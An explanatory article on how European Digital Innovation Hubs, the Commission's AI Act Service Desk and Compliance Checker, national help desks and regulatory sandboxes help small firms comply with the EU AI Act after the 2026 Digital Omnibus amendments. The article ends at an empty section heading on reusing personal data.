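# European Digital Innovation Hubs and AI Act compliance: first-line help and regulatory sandboxes

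## The hubs and their place in the AI Act

European Digital Innovation Hubs are regional centres that help small firms and public bodies take up digital technology, with public money covering much of the cost. Each hub is a consortium that offers technical tests, training, help in finding finance, and contacts. Since 2025 the European Commission has also wanted the hubs to answer first questions about the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Hubs may also point firms towards AI regulatory sandboxes, in which a public authority supervises the development and testing of an AI system before it reaches the market. Most of the first hubs were running by January 2023, before the Act existed, and had a different job. The Act gives them a much smaller role than a firm might expect from the Commission's leaflets.

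### What the Act requires, and from when

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system in a professional capacity. A start-up that sells software for screening job applications and also uses it on its own applicants is both. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that last summer's changes did not alter either definition.

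How much a provider has to do depends on what the system is for. The Act bans a few practices. Among permitted systems, the strictest requirements apply to those classed as high-risk, either because of their use, such as recruitment (Annex III), or because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I). The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation and run a quality management system. It must also complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements, and keep monitoring the system after sale. Deployers have fewer duties, though some must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. Other permitted systems carry much lighter duties, which are measures to support staff's AI literacy and, in some cases, transparency duties such as marking synthetic images.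 The Act does not cover research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

A firm of ten people may have nobody who has done any of this before. The AI Act itself refers to a lack of knowledge and expertise in the market and to small firms' limited legal and administrative capacities. Delays on the public side added to the difficulty. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, acknowledges in its recitals (the explanatory preamble) that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. It attributes this to the late preparation of technical standards, which advice cannot replace, and to the late arrival of national authorities and assessment arrangements.

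National competent authorities apply most of the Act. Each is either a market surveillance authority, which checks systems and acts against those that break the rules, or a notifying authority, which approves the independent "notified bodies" that carry out some conformity assessments. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rest. Its responsibilities include most systems whose maker, or a company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. An authority in a small provider's own country will therefore normally supervise it if it builds on somebody else's model.

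The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It also gave Member States until 2 August 2027 to have at least one national sandbox running. Many web pages, including the hub network's, still give August 2026 as the sandbox deadline, so a firm relying on them will have the date wrong by a year.

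The new dates could leave Annex III providers little time to use a sandbox. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, the high-risk rules will apply four months later, and the authority may take up to three months to decide on an application. A firm that applied on the first day could receive a decision in early November and face the full rules in early December. Annex I providers would have a year between the sandbox opening and the rules applying to them. For systems already on the market, the high-risk rules apply only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, except that systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

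The same regulation extended some of the Act's relief for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) to small mid-caps, firms that have just outgrown the SME definition, because the European Union said they face similar administrative burdens. Small mid-caps may now use a simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and may scale their quality management system to their size. For most infringements, their fines cannot exceed a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. However, they do not qualify for a further simplification of quality management, which was once open only to microenterprises and now covers SMEs without partner or linked companies.

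### The hub network

The hubs offer four standard services. "Test before invest" lets a firm try a technology, with expert help, before spending money on it. Hubs also train staff, help clients find public or private finance, and introduce them to partners, including other hubs when the expertise is not available locally. The European Commission describes the hubs as one-stop shops that work in the local language and know the local economy.

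The EU's Digital Europe Programme pays half of a funded hub's costs, and Member States, associated countries, their regions or private sources pay the rest. National governments helped choose the hubs by nominating candidates for the European calls. The first call produced 136 hubs and the second added 15. Good candidates that the EU budget could not cover received a Seal of Excellence and could still join the network if a country or region paid for them.

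In October 2025 the Commission announced that it had selected 83 hubs for renewed funding, with a stronger focus on AI. Adhimi reported the sum as €342 million in *EU funds 83 Digital Hubs with €342M to boost AI innovation*. The Commission gave 102 proposals a quality label, the STEP Seal, so 19 of them got the label without the grant. In Spain, DIHBU's *Spanish EDIHs consolidate their leadership in innovation with European support* counted ten hubs with direct EU funding for 2026–2028 and 17 with the seal.

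A second funding round followed in 2026. Ideal-ist's *Consolidation of the Network of European Digital Innovation Hubs*, which reproduces the Commission's call text and results, lists 67 proposals, 62 of which scored above the threshold. The Commission expected to award about 51 grants, with the first signed by 15 October.

The current number of hubs is hard to establish. Neither the Commission's page on the hubs nor the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network home page gives a current total, although the network held a welcome event for new members on 18 September 2026. If all 51 grants went ahead, the two rounds together would fund about 134 hubs, and there may also be some hubs with a seal but no EU grant. Mergers reduce the number. Bayern Innovativ's *A Strong Boost for AI in Bavaria* describes two Bavarian hubs combining into one from September 2026. So 134 is a rough estimate of the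 hubs with EU funding, not a count of the whole network. For a small firm, looking up its own region in the network's online catalogue is more useful than knowing the total.

The renewal gave the hubs a new label, "Experience Centres for AI". The label is part of the Commission's AI first policy, under which companies should consider AI as part of the solution to a problem while weighing its benefits and risks. In practice, the hubs' main task is now to get more firms using AI, preferably European AI. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for European AI providers*, published on 17 November 2026, invites up to 100 providers to put their products in a catalogue marked "EDIH Ready", from which hubs can pick suitable tools for their clients. A small provider could therefore find customers through a hub as well as get advice there, but the catalogue is only for finished products,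 so a firm still working out whether its system is high-risk is not ready for it.

Help with the AI Act is a modest addition to the hubs' other work. In a July 2025 leaflet, the European Commission (2025) announced that hubs would offer "first-line assistance" on the Act from that year, in close contact with the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's own help desk. The 2026 call text requires hubs to run a first-line AI help desk that gives "basic information on compliance" and points to further sources. Hubs must also coordinate their replies with the Digital Transformation Accelerator, the contractor team that trains and coordinates the network for the Commission.

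By November 2026 the hubs had served more than 50,000 organisations, and in May 2025 the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network put the SME share of services at 87%. These figures cover every kind of service, from cybersecurity courses to funding searches, so they do not show how many firms have had help with the AI Act.

### Testing facilities

The EU also co-funds Testing and Experimentation Facilities, which are easy to confuse with the hubs. These facilities are large sites where firms test mature AI products in real or near-real conditions. They fall into four groups, one each for agriculture and food, healthcare, manufacturing, and smart cities and communities.

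A hub serves a region and helps almost any small firm or public body with a digital problem, including those that only want to buy software. A testing facility serves one sector across Europe, and its typical client is the maker of the technology. The European Digital Innovation Hubs Network says the facilities help technology providers bring products from lab to market. "Test before invest" at a hub helps a buyer find out whether a tool would work in its business, while testing at a facility shows the maker whether its product performs as it should in a setting such as a hospital ward or a farm field. A small provider of a diagnostic tool might well need both, and the 2026 call text makes hubs the contact point for the facilities.

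The facilities may also be useful to bodies that help assess regulated products. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 147*, a copy of that part of the Act's preamble, the Commission should make access easier for these expert panels and laboratories as far as possible, especially for those that work on medical devices.

### What the law gives a firm that turns to a hub

Several provisions mention the hubs or allow for their involvement. In legal drafting, "shall" imposes a duty and "may" gives permission. "Should" is the usual verb in recitals, which help readers interpret a law but do not bind anyone by themselves.

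| Provision | Who is bound | Verb | Hubs named? | What a firm can demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57(4) | Nobody; authorities have a choice | may | No, only "other actors" | Nothing |
| Article 58(2)(f) | The Commission, when it writes the detailed sandbox rules | shall | Yes | Nothing directly |
| Article 58(3) | Not stated; presumably the authority running the sandbox | shall, "where relevant" | Yes | A referral, once in a sandbox |
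| Article 62(1) | Member States | shall | No | Priority access to a sandbox, if it is an SME and meets the criteria |
| Article 62(2) | Not stated; whoever sets conformity assessment fees | shall | No | A lower fee, if it is an SME provider |
| Article 62(3) | The AI Office | shall | No | Nothing individual; templates and information are for everyone |
| Recital 145 | Nobody | should | Yes | Nothing |

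Under the amended text of Article 57, the AI Act's basic article on sandboxes, authorities "may allow for the involvement of other actors within the AI ecosystem" (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). Hubs are clearly such actors, as are universities and trade associations, but this provision does not require authorities to involve any of them.

Article 58 goes further, at least in its wording. The European Commission's *Article 58*, which gives the text, still shows the old first paragraph under a notice about the Omnibus, but the two paragraphs on hubs have not changed. Paragraph 2(f) creates an indirect duty. The Commission must write rules ensuring that sandboxes make it easier to involve others, "such as" notified bodies, standards organisations, researchers, testing facilities and hubs. Since these are only examples, it is hard to see how a particular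 hub, or a firm that wanted its hub involved, could insist on the hub's inclusion.

Paragraph 3 comes closest to creating a right. Prospective providers in a sandbox, SMEs in particular, "shall be directed, where relevant" to services that include guidance on the Act, help with certification, testing facilities and hubs. A small firm already in a sandbox can reasonably ask for that referral, but it cannot demand that the hub take it on or that the help be good. The referral runs from the sandbox to the hub. The Act has no specific provision for the route most firms would expect, from the local hub to a sandbox.

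Article 62 contains the firmest promises to small firms, and hubs do not appear in it. The full text, in the European Commission's *Article 62*, requires Member States to do four things:

- give SMEs with a registered office or branch in the EU priority access to sandboxes, if they meet the conditions;
- organise awareness-raising and training on the Act that suits small firms, deployers and, where appropriate, local public authorities;
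- use existing channels, or set up new ones where appropriate, to give advice and answer queries, including queries about sandboxes;
- make it easier for SMEs to take part in writing standards.

Those who set conformity assessment fees must reduce them for SME providers in line with each provider's size and market. The AI Office must supply templates requested by the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of Member State representatives. It must also maintain a single information platform, run information campaigns, and promote good practice in public procurement.

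These duties are binding, whereas the wording for some of the same measures in the preamble, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 143*, is only that Member States "should" take them. Most of the duties are owed to small firms as a group. A country that offered no training would be in breach, but the article does not entitle a particular firm to a place on a course or to an answer within a set number of days. Priority access and the reduced fee are more concrete, though the article does not fix the size of the reduction.

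The phrase about existing channels could cover hubs. A government could meet part of its duty by using its hubs to answer queries. It could equally use a chamber of commerce or the authority's own website, and firms have no say in the choice.

National competent authorities "shall" give guidance on the Act to sandbox participants under Article 57(7), but Article 70(8) says only that they "may" give it to small firms. The state must keep a channel open for questions from a firm outside a sandbox, but the authority is free to decide how far to advise it. Hubs can usefully fill that gap, which is probably the best argument for having them do this work.

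The Omnibus did not change Article 62 or the second and third paragraphs of Article 58, so priority access to national sandboxes, free admission and reduced assessment fees are still for SMEs only. Small mid-caps get priority only in the separate EU-level sandbox that the AI Office may set up, which covers only systems under the AI Office's supervision.

The AI Act's most generous wording on the hubs is in its preamble. Under *Recital 145*, the hubs, the testing facilities and the AI-on-demand platform (an EU-funded online catalogue of AI tools) "should contribute to the implementation of this Regulation" by giving "technical and scientific support" to providers and notified bodies. The recital does not mention legal advice. Its wording has not changed since adoption, according to a *Recital 145* page checked against the official consolidated text.

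None of these provisions gives a hub a duty or a power of its own. A hub as such is not a national competent authority, so it cannot admit a firm to a sandbox or issue the documents that a firm may later use to help show compliance. A sandbox participant can avoid administrative fines under the Act by keeping to the agreed plan and following the authority's guidance in good faith. Following a hub's advice gives no protection from penalties, so a firm that acts on a mistaken answer from a hub bears the consequences itself.

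The hubs' duties come from their funding. The 2026 call makes the help desk one of their tasks and requires them to serve clients on an "open, transparent and non-discriminatory basis". A firm that a hub turned away could cite that condition, but it is part of a grant agreement between the hub and the Commission, to which the firm is not a party. These duties also last only as long as the grant.

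The Commission's detailed sandbox rules may still give hubs a more definite role, especially as the Omnibus widened those rules to cover governance and cooperation at national and EU level. Eighteen months after the Act entered into force, the Digital Transformation Accelerator was still collecting the hubs' ideas on how they might take part in sandboxes. This was its main aim at the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *AI Regulatory Sandboxes Webinar* (2026), held on 29 January.

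## Getting first answers from a hub, the Service Desk or the AI Pact

A small provider with a first question about the AI Act can ask the nearest hub, the Commission's AI Act Service Desk or, in some countries, a national help desk. The AI Pact, a voluntary Commission scheme, is less useful here because it offers webinars and pledges rather than answers to individual questions. None of these sources gives answers that bind an authority or a court, so the choice depends mostly on who is likely to understand the product and who will later supervise it.

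### What a hub can answer

Hub staff can discuss a firm's questions in the local language and may be able to look at the product itself. They may have more practice with deployers' questions than with providers'. According to the European Commission's *A brief guide about the European AI innovation ecosystem* (2025), hubs help organisations use AI tools, while AI Factories, which are supercomputing centres, serve the start-ups that develop advanced models. The guide also lists client payments among the hubs' sources of income, so a firm should ask about the price first.

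One example is AI4DigiT, a hub in Albania. Albania is outside the EU, but the Act covers providers anywhere that sell AI systems on the EU market. According to the Chamber of Commerce and Industry of Tirana's *AI4DigiT*, the hub's help desk will give guidance on the AI Act, data protection law, digital transformation and funding. The hub also plans introductory and advanced training and "practical guidance" on complying with the Act. The chamber does not promise a formal risk classification or a check of technical documents, and it lists no prices.

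The hub has about €1.15 million for three years and aims to deliver more than 200 services and assess the digital maturity of 65 SMEs. That is five or six services a month, at an average of less than €5,800 each if the whole budget is spent on them. This amount could fund a useful consultation or course for a client, but is unlikely to cover months of compliance work. The figures are still only plans, and they include no separate target for questions about the Act.

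Hub staff can learn the basics of the Act from a European Commission online course with two sessions. One covers the Act's aims, risk-based approach and provisions, and the other covers the organisations and schemes that support AI development in the EU. A series of webinars then covers the main AI support schemes and how hubs can work with them.

A hub can also earn an AI ACTor badge, which appears on its page in the network's catalogue. The hub nominates one representative, such as its coordinator or lead trainer, who must:

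- complete the online course;
- complete at least two of the webinar-based courses;
- pass the assessment on each course page;
- undertake to share what they have learned with all members of the hub.

The badge is weak evidence of legal competence. It shows that one person has taken an introduction to the Act and passed the tests, and the Commission awards it for knowledge of the wider AI support network. The person who answers a firm's question may have learned the material from a colleague. The published conditions do not include a refresher, although the Act's main deadlines changed in July 2026. A firm would learn more by asking who will answer, whether that person has legal training and whether they have dealt with a similar product.

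### The Service Desk and the Compliance Checker

The Service Desk opened on 8 October 2025, together with the Single Information Platform, the website that hosts it. The European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025) describes the desk as a team of experts working closely with the AI Office. The team may consist largely of contractors, since BABL AI's *European Commission Launches Tender to Establish AI Act Service Desk* (April 2025) reported that the Commission was looking for an external team.

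*Single Information Platform to support AI Act implementation*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, explains how to submit a question to the Service Desk. The user signs in with an EU Login account and fills in an online form in any official EU language. The desk acknowledges the question and replies by email. Users can ask, for example, whether the Act covers a product, how to classify it, whether their firm is a provider or a deployer, and which deadlines apply.

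There seem to be no public figures on how many questions the desk receives or how long it takes to reply. The Commission's help desk for the Data Act, another EU law, aims to answer within 15 working days, according to MLex's *Data Act legal helpdesk for companies set up by EU Commission* (2025). The same target may not apply to the AI Act desk.

The Commission's guide also sets no procedure or deadline for hubs to pass questions to the Service Desk. A hub might submit the form itself or tell the firm to do so. The reply comes by email, presumably to whoever submitted the form, so the firm should agree with the hub at the start who will submit it and ask to see the exact wording of the question.

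Many firms will try the Compliance Checker first. In this online questionnaire, users answer questions about their role, whether their product is an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks), and how it is used. The tool then lists the articles that probably apply, with short summaries and links to the text.

The law firm ZwillGen tested the Compliance Checker for *The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025) and found it clear for users who already understood their system in some detail. But the Checker asks users to identify their own role and to say whether they have a model or a system, which are the questions ZwillGen's clients most often need help with. The pop-up explanations mostly repeat the official wording.

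In one test, the firm ticked only three of the five elements in the Act's definition of an AI system, and the Checker apparently treated the product as outside the Act. But the definition covers a system that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so software that never learns after sale can still qualify. A user who left out that element for an otherwise typical AI product could wrongly conclude that the Act does not apply.

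Questions about general-purpose models can be even harder. In *Get your AI Act together*, Reed Smith praises the tool's links to guidance but notes that a user may need to know whether training the model took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. A small firm that adapts someone else's model may have no way of knowing this.

The Checker is still in beta, and the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Calculator* states that its results are neither legal advice nor an official position of the Commission. The office recommends consulting a lawyer about them before acting on them. The European Commission's *Legal notice* for the whole platform states that the information there is general, may be incomplete or out of date, and does not address any particular firm's circumstances. The Commission accepts no liability for it.

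That warning matters in practice. In August 2026 the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* already gave the new dates for the high-risk rules, but it listed the deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities as 31 December 2030. The legal deadline is 2 August 2030, so a provider that planned around the Commission's date would be almost five months late.

Firms can check the other tools against the platform's AI Act Explorer, which shows the text of each article with a summary and the relevant recitals. ZwillGen suggests using the Checker to find the right articles, reading them in the Explorer, and sending the Service Desk only what remains unclear. The firm can then ask a better question, because it can name the provision it is unsure about.

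### National help desks

Germany and Austria have their own help desks. The German law firm Härting reviewed the German desk in 2025, and RTR's *Service Desk for Artificial Intelligence* describes the one at Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator.

| | Germany | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | Federal Network Agency | RTR |
| Basis or start | In operation since July 2025 | Legislation from 2024 |
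| Main audience | Firms, especially SMEs and those without a legal department | The general public |
| How to ask | Contact function on the online portal | Email, or telephone on weekdays |
| Online tool | "Compliance compass" for a rough self-assessment | Chatbot on the AI Act |
| Other help | Plain-language explanations and details of free courses | Guides to duties, risk levels and penalties; newsletter in German |

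The telephone line helps firms that do not yet know how to phrase their question. The Austrian chatbot is less suitable for important decisions, since RTR presents it partly as a demonstration of how chatbots work and publishes its prompts.

Härting considers the German compass adequate for clear-cut cases but unsuitable for complex or borderline ones. The answers are not binding, and the agency accepts no liability for a classification obtained through the portal. Still, Härting expected the same agency to become Germany's market surveillance authority for AI. A reply from the body that may later inspect the product is more useful in practice than one from a hub. Firms that hesitate to describe a doubtful product to a future inspector could go to a lawyer first.

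Elsewhere, the national authority may refer a firm to the Commission's tools, as the Latvian and Czech pages do. The Single Information Platform has a directory of national contacts, although ZwillGen found its coverage uneven.

### The AI Pact

The European Commission's AI Pact has two strands. Any organisation can join the first, which consists of webinars and exchanges of practice. Under the second, firms that provide or deploy AI systems publish pledges to prepare early for the Act. At a minimum, they must pledge to adopt an AI governance strategy, identify systems likely to be high-risk, and promote AI literacy among staff. The pledges are not legally binding, and firms can sign them until the Act applies in full, now scheduled for August 2028.

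By December 2025 the Pact had 3,265 member organisations, and more than 230 of them had made pledges, according to the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025). The Commission reported that all signatories had started internal work on the core pledges. The evidence for this is weak because it had received only 105 progress reports by then, partly because newer members had not reached their reporting date. In October 2026 the European Commission was still promoting the Pact on its *AI Act* page.

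A small provider can benefit from the first strand at little cost. The European Commission held the seventh webinar, for SMEs and start-ups, on 27 November 2025. It covered hubs, sandboxes, real-world testing and the Service Desk. The recording and slides are a reasonable introduction, though any information they give about deadlines predates the Omnibus. The Commission also reports that larger members have shared tools and expertise with smaller ones. Signing the pledges better suits a firm that wants to show customers it has started work on compliance, but it gives no protection if the product later breaks the rules.

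### AI literacy and the demand for courses

Staff training is the one part of the Act that nearly every firm using AI at work might want a hub's help with. Until July 2026, Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Firms must take into account what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

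Lawmakers loosened the duty because they thought the stricter version did not suit some firms and burdened smaller ones in particular. The new article also requires the Commission and the Member States to support firms' efforts, especially those of SMEs. The Commission must publish practical examples on the Single Information Platform.

This probably weakens one reason for taking a hub course, the fear of falling short of an undefined standard. Even under the old wording, the European Commission told firms they needed no external training or certificate, and pointed to the many free courses online. But governments now have to help, and paying a hub to train local firms is an obvious way to do it. Demand may also grow among deployers of high-risk systems, who will have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. Hubs that teach staff to use a particular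 tool safely should benefit more from the change than those that lecture on the Act in general.

### Three sample questions

Suppose a start-up wants to know whether its software for ranking job applications is high-risk. It should be able to find out from the Checker or the list of uses in Annex III without waiting for a help desk, because the Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

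A system that only does a minor task in one of the listed areas is harder to classify. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its assessment before the product goes on the market, show it to the national authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. Questions about the exemption should go to the national help desk or authority if either will take them, and otherwise to the Service Desk. A hub can help the firm describe precisely what the software does, which may decide whether the exemption applies.

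The Omnibus slightly narrowed the test for AI inside a regulated product. For example, a component that serves only convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The authority responsible for that type of product is the best one to ask.

The second question, what to document, depends on the answer to the first. The provider of a high-risk system needs the technical documentation required by Annex IV. The Commission must produce a simplified form that smaller firms can use for this. The documentation must include a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for that plan, only three months before the rules start to apply to Annex III systems.

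Firms can look for official forms on the Single Information Platform and ask the Service Desk whether a requirement applies, but neither can supply the information that goes in the forms. A hub with technical staff might help a firm run tests, record the results and describe its training data. A provider that builds on a bought-in model should also write to its supplier early. The Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider will need, except for free and open-source components other than general-purpose models.

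Questions about testing on real people are for an authority from the start. Outside a sandbox, Article 60 allows providers to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before sale, alone or with a prospective customer. The provider must draw up a testing plan and get the market surveillance authority's approval, and in most cases the participants must give informed consent. The Omnibus extended this route from Annex III systems to many regulated products, such as medical devices. For others, including machinery and vehicles, access to the route depends on whether the Member State has adopted its own framework for such tests.

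A hub can help with the plan or find a partner willing to host the trial, but its encouragement does not count as permission to run it. The Checker is of little use here because it helps identify which duties apply and cannot approve a trial. If the trial involves personal data, the firm should also contact the data protection authority, because data protection law applies alongside the Act.

### What a wrong answer can cost

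The most dangerous wrong answer is a mistaken "no" to the high-risk question. A provider could put its product on the market without the required documentation or conformity assessment, and the authority could then order its withdrawal. Most breaches of a provider's duties carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and for an SME the lower figure applies. A firm with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €30,000, but losing its only product, or a customer who had relied on it, could easily cost more.

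A mistaken "yes" also does harm, even though it does not lead to a fine. The provider may pay for unnecessary compliance work or drop a harmless product. When preparing the Act, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall outside the prohibited, high-risk and transparency categories, so an overly cautious adviser will often be wrong.

The firm remains responsible, but having asked for advice may help if something goes wrong, because authorities must consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent when they set a fine. The firm should keep the answer in writing, with the date, the adviser's name and the product description it was based on. After a phone call or a meeting at a hub, it can email a short summary of the advice and ask for confirmation. It should recheck any answer from before 27 July 2026, because the law has changed.

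## Preparing for and going through a regulatory sandbox

If a firm has taken advice and still cannot tell how the AI Act applies to its product, it can ask to join a regulatory sandbox and work on the product under an authority's supervision. Sandboxes in other fields can temporarily lift legal requirements, as The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) explains. An AI Act sandbox instead offers guidance, and participants that follow that guidance are protected from fines.

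Articles 57 to 59 of the AI Act set the basic terms for regulatory sandboxes. The Digital Omnibus amended Articles 57 and 58 but not Article 59. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, which the Commission adopted on 10 November 2026, contains the detailed procedure. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), on a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, reproduces the regulation's recitals. The European Commission's draft of December 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), set out conditions and time limits article by article. Some of these may have changed before adoption, so a firm should check any figure from the draft against the adopted text before planning around it.

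### Who does what

At its January 2026 webinar, the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network presented five possible roles for hubs. A hub could be a provider's first contact, assess whether its system is ready, refer the provider to other support, help define the regulatory problem, and contribute sector knowledge during the project. The organisers were still consulting the hubs, so a firm cannot assume that its local hub does all five.

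| Stage | What a hub may add | What the authority decides | What a testing facility may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before applying | First contact, maturity assessment, referral | Any priority sectors | Test a mature product in its sector |
| Application | Help in defining the regulatory question | Whether to admit the firm | Explain which tests it could run |
| Sandbox plan | Sector expertise | Whether to agree to the plan and its safeguards | Contribute a test design |
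| Testing | Sector expertise | What guidance to give, and whether to suspend the project | Run technical tests |
| Exit | None of the five roles | What the written proof and exit report contain | Supply its test results |

According to the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, testing facilities concentrate on technical matters and sandboxes on legal ones. For example, a facility can measure how often a diagnostic tool misses a tumour, but the authority advises on whether the firm's approach to that risk meets the Act's requirements. An authority may also supervise a sandbox project at a testing facility, so a firm in the right sector might get both kinds of help in one place.

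The implementing act does not guarantee hubs a role in sandboxes. Under the draft's recitals, authorities were to ensure cooperation with hubs and testing facilities. The adopted recitals, as Europalov reproduces them, add "as appropriate", which gives an authority more room to run a sandbox without them. The adopted recitals also encourage authorities to offer testing infrastructure or refer firms to it.

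### Eligibility and application

Under the draft, any provider or prospective provider, public or private, could apply with a system not yet on the market or in service. An existing product qualified only if the provider planned to modify it substantially. A deployer could apply only together with a provider, an arrangement that would suit a start-up that needs a customer's premises or data for its tests. A provider without an office or branch in the EU needed an authorised representative and had to pay a fee.

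The AI Office must publish a list of planned and existing sandboxes. The Commission must also build an online interface where firms can ask the authorities questions and request non-binding guidance, according to the amended Article 57 on ai-act-law.eu. A firm could use the interface to find out whether it needs a sandbox.

A small firm may also be able to apply to a sandbox in another EU country. The adopted recitals favour letting any provider covered by the Act apply if it meets the conditions, and participation must have the same legal effects across the EU. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some authorities may have more resources than others and that providers might deliberately choose less stringent sandboxes. A better reason for a small firm to apply abroad is that another country's sandbox may open sooner. The firm should ask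 that country's authority early about language, local testing and any preference for particular sectors.

Before a firm applies to a sandbox, a hub can assess the firm's maturity. It might check whether the firm has a working version of the product, can state its intended purpose and knows where its training data came from. If the firm only wants to know whether the product is high-risk, a help desk is usually quicker. If it mainly needs computing power or a technical trial, the hub can refer it to an AI Factory or a testing facility. The hub's assessment does not bind the authority, and a firm can apply without one.

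SMEs take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. The draft defined these as costs beyond what the authority could reasonably expect from the sandbox plan. The authority must warn the firm of them in advance and should show on the invoice how it calculated the amount. Under the adopted recitals, public bodies get the same terms. Larger firms, including small mid-caps, may have to pay the actual cost of the services. SMEs still pay for their own staff time and lawyers, which could easily be the larger expense.

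### Selection

An eligible firm can still fail to get in. The draft told authorities to consider at least:

- whether the firm needs a sandbox because of specific regulatory or practical problems;
- how much the authority and the wider sector could learn from the project;
- its contribution to the public interest and EU policy;
- how mature and economically viable the proposal is;
- how innovative the system is.

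The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, objected to the viability test because the Act contains no such criterion and authorities might find it complex or even impossible to judge a project's economic prospects (EDPS, 2026). The objection is fair, since market surveillance authorities have no particular skill in judging which businesses will succeed. The adopted recitals discuss maturity but don't mention viability, so the Commission may have dropped the test.

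They also take a broad view of innovation. An established technique can count as innovative if it is put to a new use, and so can a new way of complying with the law or protecting fundamental rights. A firm with fairly ordinary software could therefore base its sandbox application on an unusual method of checking for discrimination.

Helping a firm define its regulatory question is probably the most valuable thing a hub can do at this stage. "Does the AI Act apply to us?" is too general to justify months of an authority's time. A firm can ask a better question by naming a requirement and explaining why it cannot tell how to meet it. The EDPS wanted authorities to look at the planned activities when selecting projects, since they might otherwise find out later that the work did not fit their priorities or resources. Applicants can avoid that problem by describing the intended tests from the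 start.

SMEs get priority access, but this does not create extra places. Under the text of Article 58 published by the European Commission, the authority must decide on an application within three months. A rejected applicant can appeal under national procedures. The adopted recitals list the right to a hearing, access to the file and reasons for the decision. An appeal may take too long for a planned product launch, though the reasons could help with a second application.

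### The sandbox plan

After selecting a project, the authority agrees on a sandbox plan with the provider. The draft required this "without undue delay" but set no fixed deadline. The plan had to cover the system, the timetable and end date, the aims and activities, and the legal requirements under examination. It also had to state whether the system processes personal data and whether the data protection authority needs to take part. Where the risks justified it, the plan included safeguards and a procedure for serious incidents.

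The two sides can change the plan by agreement. A firm should get such changes in writing, because its protection from fines depends on following the plan. It should also avoid promising too much, such as covering every high-risk requirement, because three well-defined problems could be more than enough for a small team.

Under the draft, the provider had to identify confidential information in the plan as best it could, and the authority could presume it was free to disclose the rest. The authority needed the provider's consent to publish the full exit report, but not to publish non-confidential findings. The EDPS asked the Commission to clarify how these two rules fit together. Until a firm has checked the final wording, it should mark trade secrets, customer names and security details as confidential before it signs.

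A hub with relevant experience could help choose realistic test cases or explain how the sector works. It does not have to be a party to the plan. If the hub will see confidential material, the firm should agree on the terms with it separately.

### Supervised testing and legal protection

During the project, the authority gives guidance on the Act and helps identify risks and ways to reduce them. Article 58 limits time in the sandbox to a period appropriate to the project's complexity and scale, with no fixed maximum. The authority can extend this period. Under the draft, both sides had to agree to an extension at least 30 calendar days before the planned end.

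Sandbox testing may take place in real-world conditions if the authority and the participant agree on specific terms and safeguards. The real-world testing plan forms part of the sandbox plan, so the participant doesn't have to prepare a separate document. This was one purpose of the Omnibus amendment. Machinery, vehicles and other products in Section B of Annex I can be tested in a sandbox only once the relevant product law has incorporated the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

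The authority keeps its ordinary powers. It can temporarily or permanently suspend testing or participation if nobody can effectively reduce a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The draft also listed breach of the plan and a reasoned request from the participant as grounds.

Participants that keep to the plan and terms and follow the guidance in good faith are protected from fines under the AI Act. The protection extends to another law only if the authority responsible for that law actively helped supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance. If a product uses personal data, the data protection authority therefore needs to take part in the supervision and give guidance, not just be named in the plan.

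Article 57(12) mentions both providers and prospective providers in its rule on liability, but only prospective providers in its rule on fines, so the protection from fines may not cover existing providers. Lawmakers may not have intended this difference, but a firm that enters the sandbox with a modified version of an existing product should ask the authority to confirm in writing that it is protected from fines.

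All participants remain liable for damage to third parties. If a medical tool tested under supervision injures a patient, the patient can still claim compensation, even if the firm followed every instruction. A firm should ask its insurer about this before testing on real people.

### Reusing personal data

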